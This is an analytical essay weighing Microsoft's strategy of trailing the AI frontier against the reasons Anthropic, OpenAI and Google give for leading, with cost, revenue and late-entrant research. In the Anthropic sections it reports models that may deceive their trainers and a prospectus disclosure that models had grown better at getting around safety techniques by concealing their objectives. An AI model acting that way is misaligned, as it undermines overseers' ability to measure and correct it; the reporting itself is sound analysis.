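# Should large firms lead the AI frontier or follow close behind it?

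## Microsoft's case for staying just behind the frontier

The frontier means the most capable AI models at a given time, and also the work of building them. A few companies, called frontier labs, do most of that work, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It is expensive because capability rises with compute, the computing power used to train and run a model. A lab has to secure data centers with hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, compete with rivals for researchers, and pay for many experiments that fail. A fast follower lets others go first and matches them soon after at lower cost, since it already knows what can be done and roughly how. The gap is the number of months it takes to catch up.

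Microsoft has argued more openly than most large firms for following close behind the frontier, and its position is unusual because it holds rights to a leader's work. It began investing in OpenAI in 2019, built supercomputers for it, and had put in $13.75 billion by April 2025, according to NBC San Diego's *Microsoft AI chief Suleyman sees advantage in building models*. In a new agreement that autumn, OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to Edwards (2025) in *AI won’t become a bubble*. Microsoft kept access for seven more years to OpenAI's models and other intellectual property, except consumer hardware, as Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*.

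### Suleyman's "off-frontier" models

In April 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division (MAI), said Microsoft would build "off-frontier" models, three to six months behind the best, and "play a very tight second". One reason was that waiting makes it cheaper to build a model for a specific use. Another was that Microsoft didn't need to pay for discoveries that OpenAI was already paying for.

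Microsoft's customers hardly noticed this lag, because its products ran on OpenAI's models and only its own training was months behind. OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and Microsoft added a similar feature to its Copilot assistant within weeks, as NBC San Diego noted. In the same interview, Suleyman said it was "mission-critical" for Microsoft to manage AI by itself in the long run, though he expected the partnership with OpenAI to last until at least 2030.

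### Nadella's argument, step by step

Nadella gave the fuller case in the November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis. They asked why, if models come to do days of work on their own, the companies that make them would not keep all the profit.

Nadella began with GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, as an example of how people already use models. Its "auto" setting picks a model for each request and can use several to complete a task. A customer on that setting has little reason to care which company's model it used. This is commoditization, in which rival models become interchangeable and compete on price, and the profit moves elsewhere.

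Nadella expects there will always be a fairly capable open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. This limits what a lab can charge, since customers who find its price too high can switch to the open model. He therefore says a model company "may have a winner's curse", because it does the hard work of innovating and is then "one copy away" from seeing the innovation commoditized.

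Economists use "winner's curse" to describe a different problem. Suppose ten firms bid for an oil field that is worth the same to all of them, and each has only a rough estimate of how much oil it holds. The firm with the most optimistic estimate tends to win, and so tends to overpay, but it can protect itself by bidding less. In Nadella's version, the winner's model may be as good as the firm hoped, and the loss comes later, when others copy it. Bidding less would not prevent that. Nadella's concern is closer to David Teece's 1986 question of whether the profits from an invention go to the inventor or to the owner of complementary assets such as customers and distribution.

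In Nadella's view, the profits go to whoever owns the scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it the tools, data, memory and checks it needs to finish a task. Models are still uneven, and scaffolding makes up for their weak spots. The firm that runs it also collects data on how real work gets done, and can train an open model on that data and move most of its tasks to that model. Nadella's example was Excel Agent. Microsoft placed a model inside the Office system and taught it to work directly with formulas and other native parts of a spreadsheet instead of a picture of the screen. The example is a little awkward for the argument, since the model came from OpenAI's GPT family and Microsoft could rework it so deeply only because it held the rights. Nadella also granted that the older hope of building a successful company by wrapping someone else's model had "probably gotten debunked".

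The final part of the commercial case is that a toolmaker using one lab's model will switch to another if the lab raises its price. This requires several models of similar quality. Nadella said that if one model is better than all the others "with massive distance", the winner takes everything.

Microsoft applies the same reasoning to its data centers. A network laid out for one model architecture could lose its value after a single technical change, so Nadella wants buildings that suit many families of models and several generations of chips. Keeping this flexibility has meant giving up capacity. In the second half of 2024 Microsoft dropped sites it had planned to lease, and competitors took them. Dylan Patel cut his forecast of Microsoft's 2028 capacity from 12 or 13 gigawatts to about 9.5, and he expected Oracle, then a fifth of Microsoft's size in this business, to overtake it by the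 end of 2027. Nadella answered that Microsoft did not want the business of hosting one model company on a limited contract.

Staying just behind the frontier saves money on training but not on construction. Microsoft's capital spending had roughly tripled in two years, and the company aimed to increase its training capacity tenfold every 18 to 24 months, largely to serve OpenAI.

### What the interviewers pressed on

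The most damaging evidence against Microsoft's case came from its own product, GitHub Copilot. Dylan Patel estimates that at the end of 2024 Copilot had nearly all of the market for AI coding assistants, with revenue running at about $500 million a year. By his estimates, the market was running at $5 billion to $6 billion a year later, and Copilot had about $1 billion of it, a share of less than a quarter.

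Nadella replied that a smaller share of a far larger market can be the better business. Microsoft has a smaller share of cloud computing than it had of the server market, but he said cloud computing is larger "by orders of magnitude". Most of the code that rival assistants write is still stored on GitHub, the code-hosting site that Microsoft owns. Nadella planned to sell access there to many companies' agents in one subscription, as cable television bundles channels, but he said Microsoft had "no birthright" to any of this business.

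A weaker model doesn't seem to explain GitHub Copilot's fall in share, because Copilot offered both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Cursor, a rival assistant, rose to about the same revenue although its maker was not a frontier lab. Microsoft lost ground in scaffolding, where Nadella argues a follower can win. Anthropic's own coding assistant, Claude Code, had also reached about the same revenue. Its success is a further difficulty for Nadella's argument, because it shows that a lab can build its own scaffolding and sell it with its model. Dylan Patel also pointed out that Anthropic's margins widened during 2025 despite the open models, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that models are becoming commodities.

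Dwarkesh Patel asked why a special connection to Excel should matter if a model can soon use a computer as well as a person can. Nadella answered that Microsoft's business would turn from tools for people into infrastructure for agents. Each agent needs a computer, an identity, storage, security and a record of what it did, and Microsoft can charge for every agent as it now charges for every user. This answer is reasonable for Microsoft, but it is less useful to a follower that does not already run the systems where companies keep their documents.

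Continual learning is a model's ability to keep learning from its work after release. Dwarkesh Patel described a leading model that works in every kind of job and pools what all its copies learn, so that its lead keeps growing. Nadella agreed that if only one model were in broad use, had access to all the data and kept learning, it would be "game set match and you shut shop". He thought this unlikely because no single model dominates even coding, and because he expected customers to use different models for different purposes, as they do with databases. He did not expect such network effects in every field, country and type of customer at once. The whole case for following depends on this forecast that no single model will dominate the market.

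Dylan Patel asked what would happen after seven years, when Microsoft's access to OpenAI's models runs out. Nadella answered by promising a "world-class superintelligence team" to prepare for future breakthroughs, rather than by defending the strategy of following. He named recruits from Google's Gemini project and DeepMind, and said the team would avoid repeating OpenAI's work for now. MAI's first text model, trained on only about 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, had entered a public ranking of chatbots at around 13th place and had since fallen to 36th. Microsoft could tolerate the low ranking because it had access to OpenAI's model, and Nadella therefore thought of the company as already "having a frontier-class model".

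### The turn of 2026

In January 2026, a team of Microsoft engineers was in a race and "behind", Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Microsoft's distribution, supposedly the follower's great asset, was slow to bring in paying users. Fewer than 4.5% of Microsoft 365's 450 million users were paying for Copilot that spring. By October, according to Open Magazine's *Microsoft’s AI strategy*, paid seats had passed 30 million, still under 7% of the same base.

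Microsoft responded by buying more of other labs' work and by starting to build its own family of models in earnest. Copilot can now send a request to ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or one of Microsoft's own models. In June Microsoft released seven models for tasks such as coding, transcription, and image and voice generation. It stressed that it had built them from scratch, a point that came up in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*. ITPro reported that in July Nadella was offering the models to customers as a way to rely less on costly frontier models.

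Dwarkesh Patel had asked why Microsoft did not distill OpenAI's models, that is, train its own on their outputs, as its rights seemed to allow. Distillation is about the cheapest way to follow, so it would be odd for a company that only wanted to follow cheaply to pass it up. Training from scratch makes more sense for a company that expects to need its own research lab when a license expires, because it has good reason to learn the whole process.

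The division's own language also suggested that it wanted to lead rather than remain a tight second. *Microsoft Build 2026* (Microsoft AI, 2026), the text of its June keynote, forecast that developers would apply a thousand times more compute to frontier models within a few years. It also said the division was building towards "Humanist Superintelligence", meaning highly capable AI that serves people and does not replace them. *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that Suleyman told staff in October that Microsoft had trained a model better than OpenAI's flagship with a quarter of the computing power.

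In November Nadella published a roadmap that again emphasized cost. O’Shei (2026), in *Outcome per dollar becomes the frontier metric*, describes its two main parts: MAI Base 2, Microsoft's own pretraining effort, and Rocket, a system for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in runs that last weeks or months. Rocket aims to get models to finish tasks in fewer steps. Microsoft pays more upfront for training and less each time a customer uses the model.

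### Three to six months behind, at a fraction of the compute

Nadella gave figures for the policy at *The New York Times*' DealBook Summit on November 18, 2026, in a recorded conversation with Andrew Ross Sorkin. *Satya Nadella at DealBook* (Constantin, 2026), written for the technology site The Next Web, summarized his point as Microsoft being able to trail the frontier on far less compute. *Microsoft* (2026), from the Slovenian magazine Monitor, reported him as saying that a lag of three to six months is acceptable as long as Microsoft can build its models with 5 to 20% of the compute that the most capable ones need. These figures are secondhand, though the lag fits Suleyman's "three or six months" of the year before.

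How good a trade is it? Suppose that a generation of frontier models costs $5 billion to train, that cost moves in step with compute, and that a generation lasts a year. These are round numbers for illustration. A follower then spends between $250 million and $1 billion and saves between $4 billion and $4.75 billion. Against this it must set the profit on sales that it loses by being late. Lost revenue cancels the saving when

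lost revenue × gross margin = training cost saved.

| Follower's compute | Saving | Break-even at 40% margin | At 60% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the leader's | $4.75 billion | $11.9 billion | $7.9 billion | $5.9 billion |
| 20% of the leader's | $4.0 billion | $10.0 billion | $6.7 billion | $5.0 billion |

At a 60% margin, Microsoft can lose about $7 billion to $8 billion of revenue a year by staying behind the frontier before leading would have been cheaper. Its cloud business, Azure, has revenue of more than $100 billion, so a loss of 7 or 8% there would be enough. The loss in the coding market has been smaller. If GitHub Copilot had kept half of that market in late 2025 instead of $1 billion of it, Microsoft would have had perhaps $1.8 billion more in revenue, far too little to justify $5 billion of training. With the same shares, the loss would reach $7 billion to $8 billion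 if the market grew to between $21 billion and $25 billion, and it had just grown tenfold in a year.

The trade is worse than it appears in the table for two reasons. First, a follower pays fees when it sends hard tasks to another company's frontier model, and at a 60% margin, every $1 billion in fees lowers the break-even point by about $1.7 billion. Second, the calculation covers only one generation, and in later years the follower may be unable to win back customers it has already lost.

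### "The Two Frontiers of Intelligence"

Nadella had spent much of 2026 trying to change what the word "frontier" refers to. In June he wrote, in an essay that Lockwood quotes, that the real opportunity was not in picking the best model, and he told Stratechery that he wanted every company to have its own "hill-climbing machine", a system that improves from the company's own work. On the *All-In* podcast in September, he compared closed models to Windows and open ones to Linux. He also said a firm could test its dependence by swapping out the underlying model; if the results collapse, the firm is captive to its supplier. *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型* (林, 2026) is a Chinese-language account of the interview.

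*The Two Frontiers of Intelligence* (Nadella, 2026), the December essay, is the most careful version of the case. It separates the frontier of building intelligence from the frontier of building with it, and measures the second by the cost of a given outcome. It follows George Stigler's 1961 analysis of search, in which a shopper gains less from each further price quote and should stop when the next quote costs more than it is likely to save. Nadella wants firms to buy intelligence in the same way. As an invented example, suppose a stronger model cuts errors by half a percentage point. The improvement is worth ten cents a case if an error costs $20, but $5,000 a case if an error costs $1 million.

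His evidence is that many office tasks are already near the point where a better model adds little. Unilever worked with Microsoft on a system for processing trade claims. It began with a frontier model, built a benchmark, collected records of the system's runs, and then tuned open-weight models until they did about as well on that benchmark for a fraction of the cost. Microsoft also uses "decision engines", small classifiers that choose among fixed options in milliseconds, to decide whether a request needs a large model. GitHub Copilot Fusion, which combines several models, had just ranked first on a coding-agent index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

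Nadella adds a newer reason for restraint, which is that an extremely capable model that is not aligned, meaning it does not reliably do what its users intend, may be a security risk inside a company that only needs it for routine work such as invoicing. *Satya Nadella’s two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he had told another podcast in October that he had been wrong to think alignment would come with scale.

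This argument seems right for work that companies already know how to describe, since handling a trade claim does not get harder when a new model comes out. But the essay's method starts with "the most capable model you have", which the firm uses to understand the problem and to collect examples for cheaper models later. The method therefore depends on somebody continuing to make capable models. Nadella also expects the larger gains to come from redesigning work, where nobody yet knows how much intelligence is worth paying for.

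### One strategy or two?

Microsoft appears to have two strategies, which Nadella tends to describe as if they were one. The first is commercial. Microsoft owns the scaffolding and the cloud, buys or licenses the best model when a task needs it, and supplies cheap models for everything else. This strategy has been fairly constant since April 2025, and the DealBook remark and the December essay are both defenses of it. The second strategy is a hedge against the first one failing. The superintelligence team, the models built from scratch and Suleyman's comparison with OpenAI make little sense if Microsoft is content to stay six months behind. They make good sense as a hedge, because Microsoft's access to OpenAI's models ends around 2032 and Nadella has said what happens if a single model wins.

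## Why Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind want to lead

Nadella treats the frontier mainly as a cost. The companies that try to lead give several reasons, and the oldest is safety rather than profit. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the fullest early account of why a company worried about AI would develop it.

### Anthropic's argument from safety research

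Anthropic believes that safety research makes little progress without experiments, and that experiments on small models can mislead because large models differ from them in kind and sometimes change suddenly as they grow. For example, a tendency to deceive its trainers might appear only in a model of nearly human ability. Some safety methods also need a capable model to work, such as debate, in which two copies of a model argue opposite sides to help a person judge a question that is too hard to check directly. If future models are dangerous, Anthropic expects that only tests on large models will produce compelling evidence of it. Renting access to a rival's model would not be enough, because researchers need to retrain the model and examine its internal workings.

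This is a good case for working near the frontier, but a weaker one for being first. In 2023 Anthropic worried that careful researchers would only ever see systems "far behind the frontier", but Suleyman's lag of three to six months is not far behind. Anthropic itself trained the first Claude in spring 2022, kept it for research, and released it only when the gap to the best public models had narrowed.

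Anthropic's supporters also say that a leader can influence its rivals. The 2023 essay briefly suggests that if safety methods make models more valuable, other developers will have a reason to invest in those methods. Anthropic has since pointed out that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft all have policies resembling its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to a model's capabilities. The similarity is some evidence of influence, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic's lead was the cause.

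Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, wrote in *The Checklist* that the company's safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology, which it could lose through a shortage of compute or one botched training run. The essay doesn't argue from revenue, but its reasoning supports such an argument. Compute costs money, and customers pay most for the best models, so leading helps a company fund the compute it needs.

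In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a reason to lead rather than follow close behind. He argues that stopping is unworkable because if one company declines to build powerful AI, others will build it nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would continue. He proposes denying those states advanced chips to give the democracies a few years to build more carefully.

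### Does a careful leader feed the race?

Critics object that every strong Claude model gives OpenAI and Google a reason to release sooner and spend more, so a company founded to make AI safer ends up speeding up its development. Anthropic called this a "difficult trade-off" in 2023. Some of the best evidence for the objection comes from SemiAnalysis, Dylan Patel's research firm, which admires Anthropic as a business. It wrote that Anthropic could "truly make OpenAI dance", and that by selling shares first it would push OpenAI to raise the capital for an even larger build-out.

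Anthropic calls its position a calculated bet. If powerful AI is coming regardless, it would rather have safety-minded developers at the frontier than leave the frontier to others. The bet assumes that the race would look much the same without Anthropic. That was easy to believe in 2021, when Anthropic was a small research company, but it is harder to believe now that Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) has placed the company ahead of OpenAI and xAI in June.

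A second difficulty is that frontier research might deliver its warning too late. Anthropic's 2023 essay described a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can make very capable AI safe and so nobody should build it, and added that this scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. Anthropic has since reported a related problem in its October 2026 prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". This concession that evidence may get worse as models improve conflicts with the research case for leading, which assumes that better models yield better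 evidence.

Anthropic's policy on pausing has also changed. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pause training if a model's capabilities outpaced the safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what rivals did. It kept a narrower commitment to delay development if it judges both that it has a significant lead and that the risk of catastrophe is high. In June, the company supported a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped on the same terms, Fortune (2026) reported. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will host outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only together with the rest of the industry.

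On this point, the rivals seem to have influenced Anthropic rather than the other way around. The narrower commitment also stops applying in a close race, because Anthropic can delay on its own only when it is well ahead. Every competitor that stays a few months behind therefore makes such a delay less likely.

### OpenAI's charter and its assist clause

OpenAI made a similar claim earlier, in its 2018 charter, which says it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough to influence how AI affects society. In the charter's assist clause, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before it does. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The charter defines artificial general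 intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

OpenAI's charter leaves the terms to case-by-case agreements. It doesn't name anyone to decide whether a rival is value-aligned or to estimate its chances of success, and OpenAI has never shown how it would invoke the clause. Anthropic would be an obvious candidate for help, but OpenAI still competes with it. A company with outside shareholders and large debts to its suppliers would also find it hard to hand over its staff and chips. The clause is best read as a statement of intent, written when OpenAI was a nonprofit with little to lose.

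In January 2025, after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Reddit users that OpenAI would "maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years". Two months later Ben Thompson of Stratechery asked him whether a site with a billion daily users or the best model would be worth more in five years, and Altman chose the site. His answer is close to Nadella's view that profit goes to whoever has the customers. But Altman didn't rely on the customers staying when Google's models caught up in late 2025. He declared a "code red" and moved staff back to improving ChatGPT.

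### What Google's recovery shows

Google is the best-known case of a large company that lost the lead and got it back. In 2017 its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, but OpenAI turned it into a product that people wanted, ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. Google's answer, Bard, made a factual error in its first advertisement in February 2023, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion of market value in a day.

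In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, under Demis Hassabis and had them build one family of models, Gemini. In 2024 it paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal with the startup Character.AI that brought back Noam Shazeer, an inventor of the transformer. Gemini 2.5 Pro led the public chatbot rankings on its release in March 2025, 28 months after ChatGPT appeared, and Gemini 3 led on most standard tests that November.

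A lead in models can therefore be temporary, but it's less clear that any large firm could do what Google did. Google had used AI chips of its own design since 2015, so it depended less on Nvidia than its rivals did. It also had data from Search and YouTube, profits to pay for years of mistakes, and one of the strongest groups of researchers in the field. Anthropic caught up without most of these advantages, though it needed very large sums from investors. It started after OpenAI, has no search engine, and rents most of its computing power.

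Neither Google nor Anthropic was a follower in Nadella's sense, though. Google kept training very large models throughout, and Anthropic never planned to use a fraction of the leader's compute. Their records show that a firm trying hard to lead can come from behind, but they are weak evidence that a firm training on 5 to 20% of the leader's compute can catch up when it matters. Google's recovery was also incomplete, because hundreds of millions of people had meanwhile made a habit of using ChatGPT. By June 2026 Anthropic seemed to have the lead in models, but Axios thought that lead "could be fleeting" because Google was planning to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure.

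### AI that speeds up AI research

Nadella conceded that the game would be over if one widely used model learned from every job. A lab could also pull away more quickly with a model that becomes very good at just one job, AI research. The lab would use its model to write code and run experiments, so the next model would arrive sooner and could do more of the work on its successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the stages so far, from people writing code by hand to agents that work for hours and delegate to other agents. The last stage would be "closing the loop", in which AI systems build and train their own successors. Mowshowitz considers this the core of the business plan in Anthropic's prospectus, where the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't reach that stage.

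METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated Anthropic with unusual access and estimated that it was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. This outside estimate is better evidence than Anthropic's own warning earlier in the year, which some experts doubted, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

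In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compared METR's report with Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July. The policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is progress, plausibly due to automation, at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much. Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

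The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its forecasts sharply as a result. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported little change in August. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted METR's figures into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. Barring a deliberate slowdown, all its forecasters now expect that AI will probably become a better research staff in 2027 than the best human researchers working without it. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35 to 65%. If the higher estimates are right, at least one developer already meets the two-year condition in OpenAI's charter.

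What would such a speed-up do to a follower? Suppose that it starts four months behind and gets no acceleration of its own. After a year its deficit, counted in months of ordinary progress, is

4 + 12 × (speed-up − 1).

With a speed-up of 1.7, the deficit grows to about 12 months. Applying the same 80% share to the ends of METR's range gives speed-ups of about 1.2 and 2.4, which produce deficits of about 7 and 21 months. The follower could be in mild trouble at the low end or out of the market at the high end.

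But a follower may accelerate too. If it reaches each level of capability four months after the leader, it stays four months behind even as the difference in capability widens. The gap in time grows only if something stops the follower from reproducing the speed-up. The follower may lack the compute for experiments, or the leader may keep its best models for internal use. If the leader sells those models, its rivals can use them in their own research.

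The forecasters' evidence is about the speed of one lab and does not show that lab leaving its closest rivals behind. Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI in practical model quality in the third quarter of 2026, just before METR's estimate appeared. OpenAI presumably benefits from the same kind of automation. The danger of falling behind seems greater for companies that have chosen to train with much less compute, because faster researchers still need chips to run their experiments.

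### What leading has earned

During the Nadella interview, Dylan Patel said that Anthropic's gross margin on inference (running a finished model for customers) had risen from well below 40% to more than 60% in 2025. That margin excludes the cost of training, which a follower hopes to save, so it can't show by itself whether leading is profitable.

Anthropic's prospectus and later press reports give more detail. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) lists the revenue for each quarter. The operating margins come from *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) and, for the third quarter, from Mowshowitz. They exclude items such as share-based pay.

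| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | −13% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 19% |
| Third | $16.8 billion | 11% |

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge for the rise in value of notes that convert into shares. Its operating loss was $693 million, and operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash.

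Anthropic's total compute spending is more informative. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company earned less than 70 cents in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute at the end of 2025, and $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026. This implies that compute spending fell from about $1.45 to 48 cents per dollar of revenue. If Patel's margin is right, serving customers took only about 40 cents of the $1.45, and most of the rest presumably went on training and research. The ratio fell because revenue grew faster than compute spending, not because Anthropic stopped training large models.

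Published figures for Anthropic's gross margin vary widely. Before the prospectus was public, PitchBook (2026) estimated about 44% for the second quarter, while Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, took a figure of 85% from the filing. The two can hardly measure the same thing. An 85% margin in the second quarter would leave only $1.7 billion for costs, less than a third of that quarter's compute bill, so the higher figure must exclude most training. Nearly half of Anthropic's sales go through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) notes that Anthropic reports revenue before deducting marketplace fees, which makes its revenue look larger beside that of rivals that deduct them.

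OpenAI's record is much worse. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to accounts reported in the press and summarized in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) noted that in October 2026 OpenAI's revenue was reportedly running $20 billion below earlier projections. Alphabet doesn't publish a separate profit figure for Gemini. The evidence that leading is profitable therefore comes mostly from one company, Anthropic, over about two quarters.

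### Are models becoming commodities?

Prices give some support to both leading and following. In March 2023 OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-4 to read a million tokens, the word fragments that models process. Sixteen months later it charged 15 cents for GPT-4o mini, which ranked above the original GPT-4 in public chatbot comparisons, so the price of roughly the same ability had fallen 200-fold. Yet Anthropic kept the price of its mid-range Sonnet models at $3 per million tokens read from March 2024 through late 2025, while the models improved greatly. It cut the price of its top model, Opus, by two-thirds in November 2025, but its margins were still rising, so the cost of running its models must have been falling too.

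Old capability quickly becomes a commodity, but customers keep paying for the newest. A leader has to recover its training costs before the others catch up. At a 60% margin, the $5 billion generation of models in the earlier illustration needs $8.3 billion of sales to pay for itself, and Anthropic's total sales in the third quarter were twice that. Some of those customers would have bought an older model anyway, so this comparison overstates the gain from leading, but one wouldn't expect such sales from a company under Nadella's "winner's curse".

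Analysts disagree about how long this can last. SemiAnalysis believes that Anthropic has pricing power and could become the first company worth $6 trillion. *Nadella's truth*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, leaned towards Nadella's view that models will be interchangeable, though it pointed out that he has his own reasons to believe this as head of the largest software incumbent. It was published in November 2025, before most of this revenue existed. Investors have mostly sided with the optimists. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 on November 18, 2026, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The shares opened 34% higher the next day, according to Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026).

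Anthropic would have to grow a great deal to justify that price. In June, PitchBook calculated that a valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. If required revenue rises in proportion to valuation, a $1.5 trillion valuation would require about $540 billion to $700 billion, or eight to ten times Anthropic's third-quarter rate.

Customers can also react quickly. In the third quarter, revenue growth slowed from 147% to 45%, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to models that users liked less and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra, though seasonal demand may have contributed. If Mowshowitz is right, customers do substitute one model for another, as Nadella says, but those who left seem to have gone to another frontier lab rather than to a follower's cheaper model.

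This makes falling behind expensive for a lab with fixed costs. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its obligations remain. Tully counts $630 billion of compute commitments, of which Anthropic cannot cancel about $441 billion. That is more than six years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Microsoft is one of the suppliers Anthropic will pay, and it received close to half of what OpenAI spent in 2025. A follower that owns data centers can therefore profit from the leaders' spending without reaching the frontier itself, as long as the leaders can pay.

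## Meta, Apple and Amazon, and what research on late entrants predicts

*Profiting from technological innovation* (Teece, 1986) offers the theory closest to Nadella's case. It supports much of that case, but only under conditions that Meta, Apple and Amazon do not all meet.

### Who profits when an invention is easy to copy

*Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, Teece's revised version of the paper, uses the CAT scanner as a main example. EMI, a British company better known for its records, introduced the scanner in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training and servicing that EMI could not supply. General Electric and Technicare already sold and serviced medical equipment, and they copied the scanner's essential features. By 1978 EMI had lost the lead. In 1979 its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, and the collapse of the scanner business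 forced EMI to accept a rescue.

If an invention is hard to copy, because of a strong patent or a well-kept secret, the inventor has time to build the other assets the business needs. If it is easy to copy, the profit goes to whoever owns those complementary assets, such as the service network that EMI lacked. Owning them matters most once the market has settled on a standard design, because firms then compete on price and volume. An inventor can rent general-purpose assets from many suppliers, but assets that suit only this product are hard to rent, and a firm that controls the whole supply of them could take nearly all the profit.

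Frontier models are hard to copy for some months and much easier after that. A lab can keep its model's parameters secret, and a copier still needs a lot of compute, but no patent covers what a model can do, and researchers move between companies. In *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, Teece (2018) classed AI as an "enabling technology", one that keeps improving and helps other firms invent things. He thought the pioneers of such technologies could typically keep "only a tiny fraction of the value". Anthropic's sales are consistent with this, since a tiny fraction of AI's value to the whole economy could still make a few labs very profitable.

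Teece also advises that a firm can safely buy what several suppliers compete to provide, but should own anything scarce that its product depends on, because a partner may learn the business and become a competitor. His examples of successful followers include IBM, which started selling personal computers in 1981, six years after a small company called MITS, and bought the operating system from Microsoft. Teece thought in the 1980s that IBM "may have irreversibly eclipsed Apple". But although IBM had the customers and the sales force, much of the profit in personal computers went to Microsoft and to Intel, whose processors IBM had also chosen to buy. IBM sold the business to Lenovo in 2005.

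### How late the successful followers were

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, tested the common belief that the first firm in a market has an advantage. Earlier studies had found that pioneers held about 30% of their markets, but those studies used databases that left out failed firms and relied on survivors' accounts of their own history. In one database, 52% of firms called themselves pioneers. Golder and Tellis instead used magazines and books published when each market was young. They covered about 500 brands in 50 product categories and had enough information to calculate rates for 36 of them. They defined a pioneer as the first firm to sell a product, and an early leader as the firm with the largest share when sales began to grow quickly.

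| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market at the time of the study | 11% | 53% |

The early leaders had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, or five years in categories that began after the Second World War. The firms leading at the time of the study had entered an average of 20 years after the pioneers, or 11 in the postwar categories. Chux, for example, sold disposable diapers from 1950, and Pampers entered the market in 1961.

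These figures make following look safer than it is. Golder and Tellis chose the pioneers for being first but the early leaders for having already won a large share, so the table leaves out every follower that failed. It shows that pioneers often fail, but not that a firm that decides to follow has a 53% chance of leading. The study also measured market share, not profit, so a pioneer that made good money for five years and then left the market counts as a failure.

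Golder and Tellis attribute the success of latecomers to a willingness to commit large resources to building the market. Their evidence therefore supports entering late more than it supports Nadella's hope of getting by on a fraction of the leader's compute. Anthropic, which began selling Claude almost three years after OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, arguably fits this pattern of late entry and heavy spending better than Microsoft does.

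*First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) lists four advantages of entering late. A latecomer can use knowledge the pioneer paid to acquire, wait until the technology and the market are clearer, enter when the technology changes, and exploit the pioneer's reluctance to adapt. The paper also lists advantages of entering first: a technical lead, first claim on scarce resources, and loyal customers. In AI, the scarce resources include chips and sites with enough electricity. Competitors may take these while a company waits, as they took the sites Microsoft gave up.

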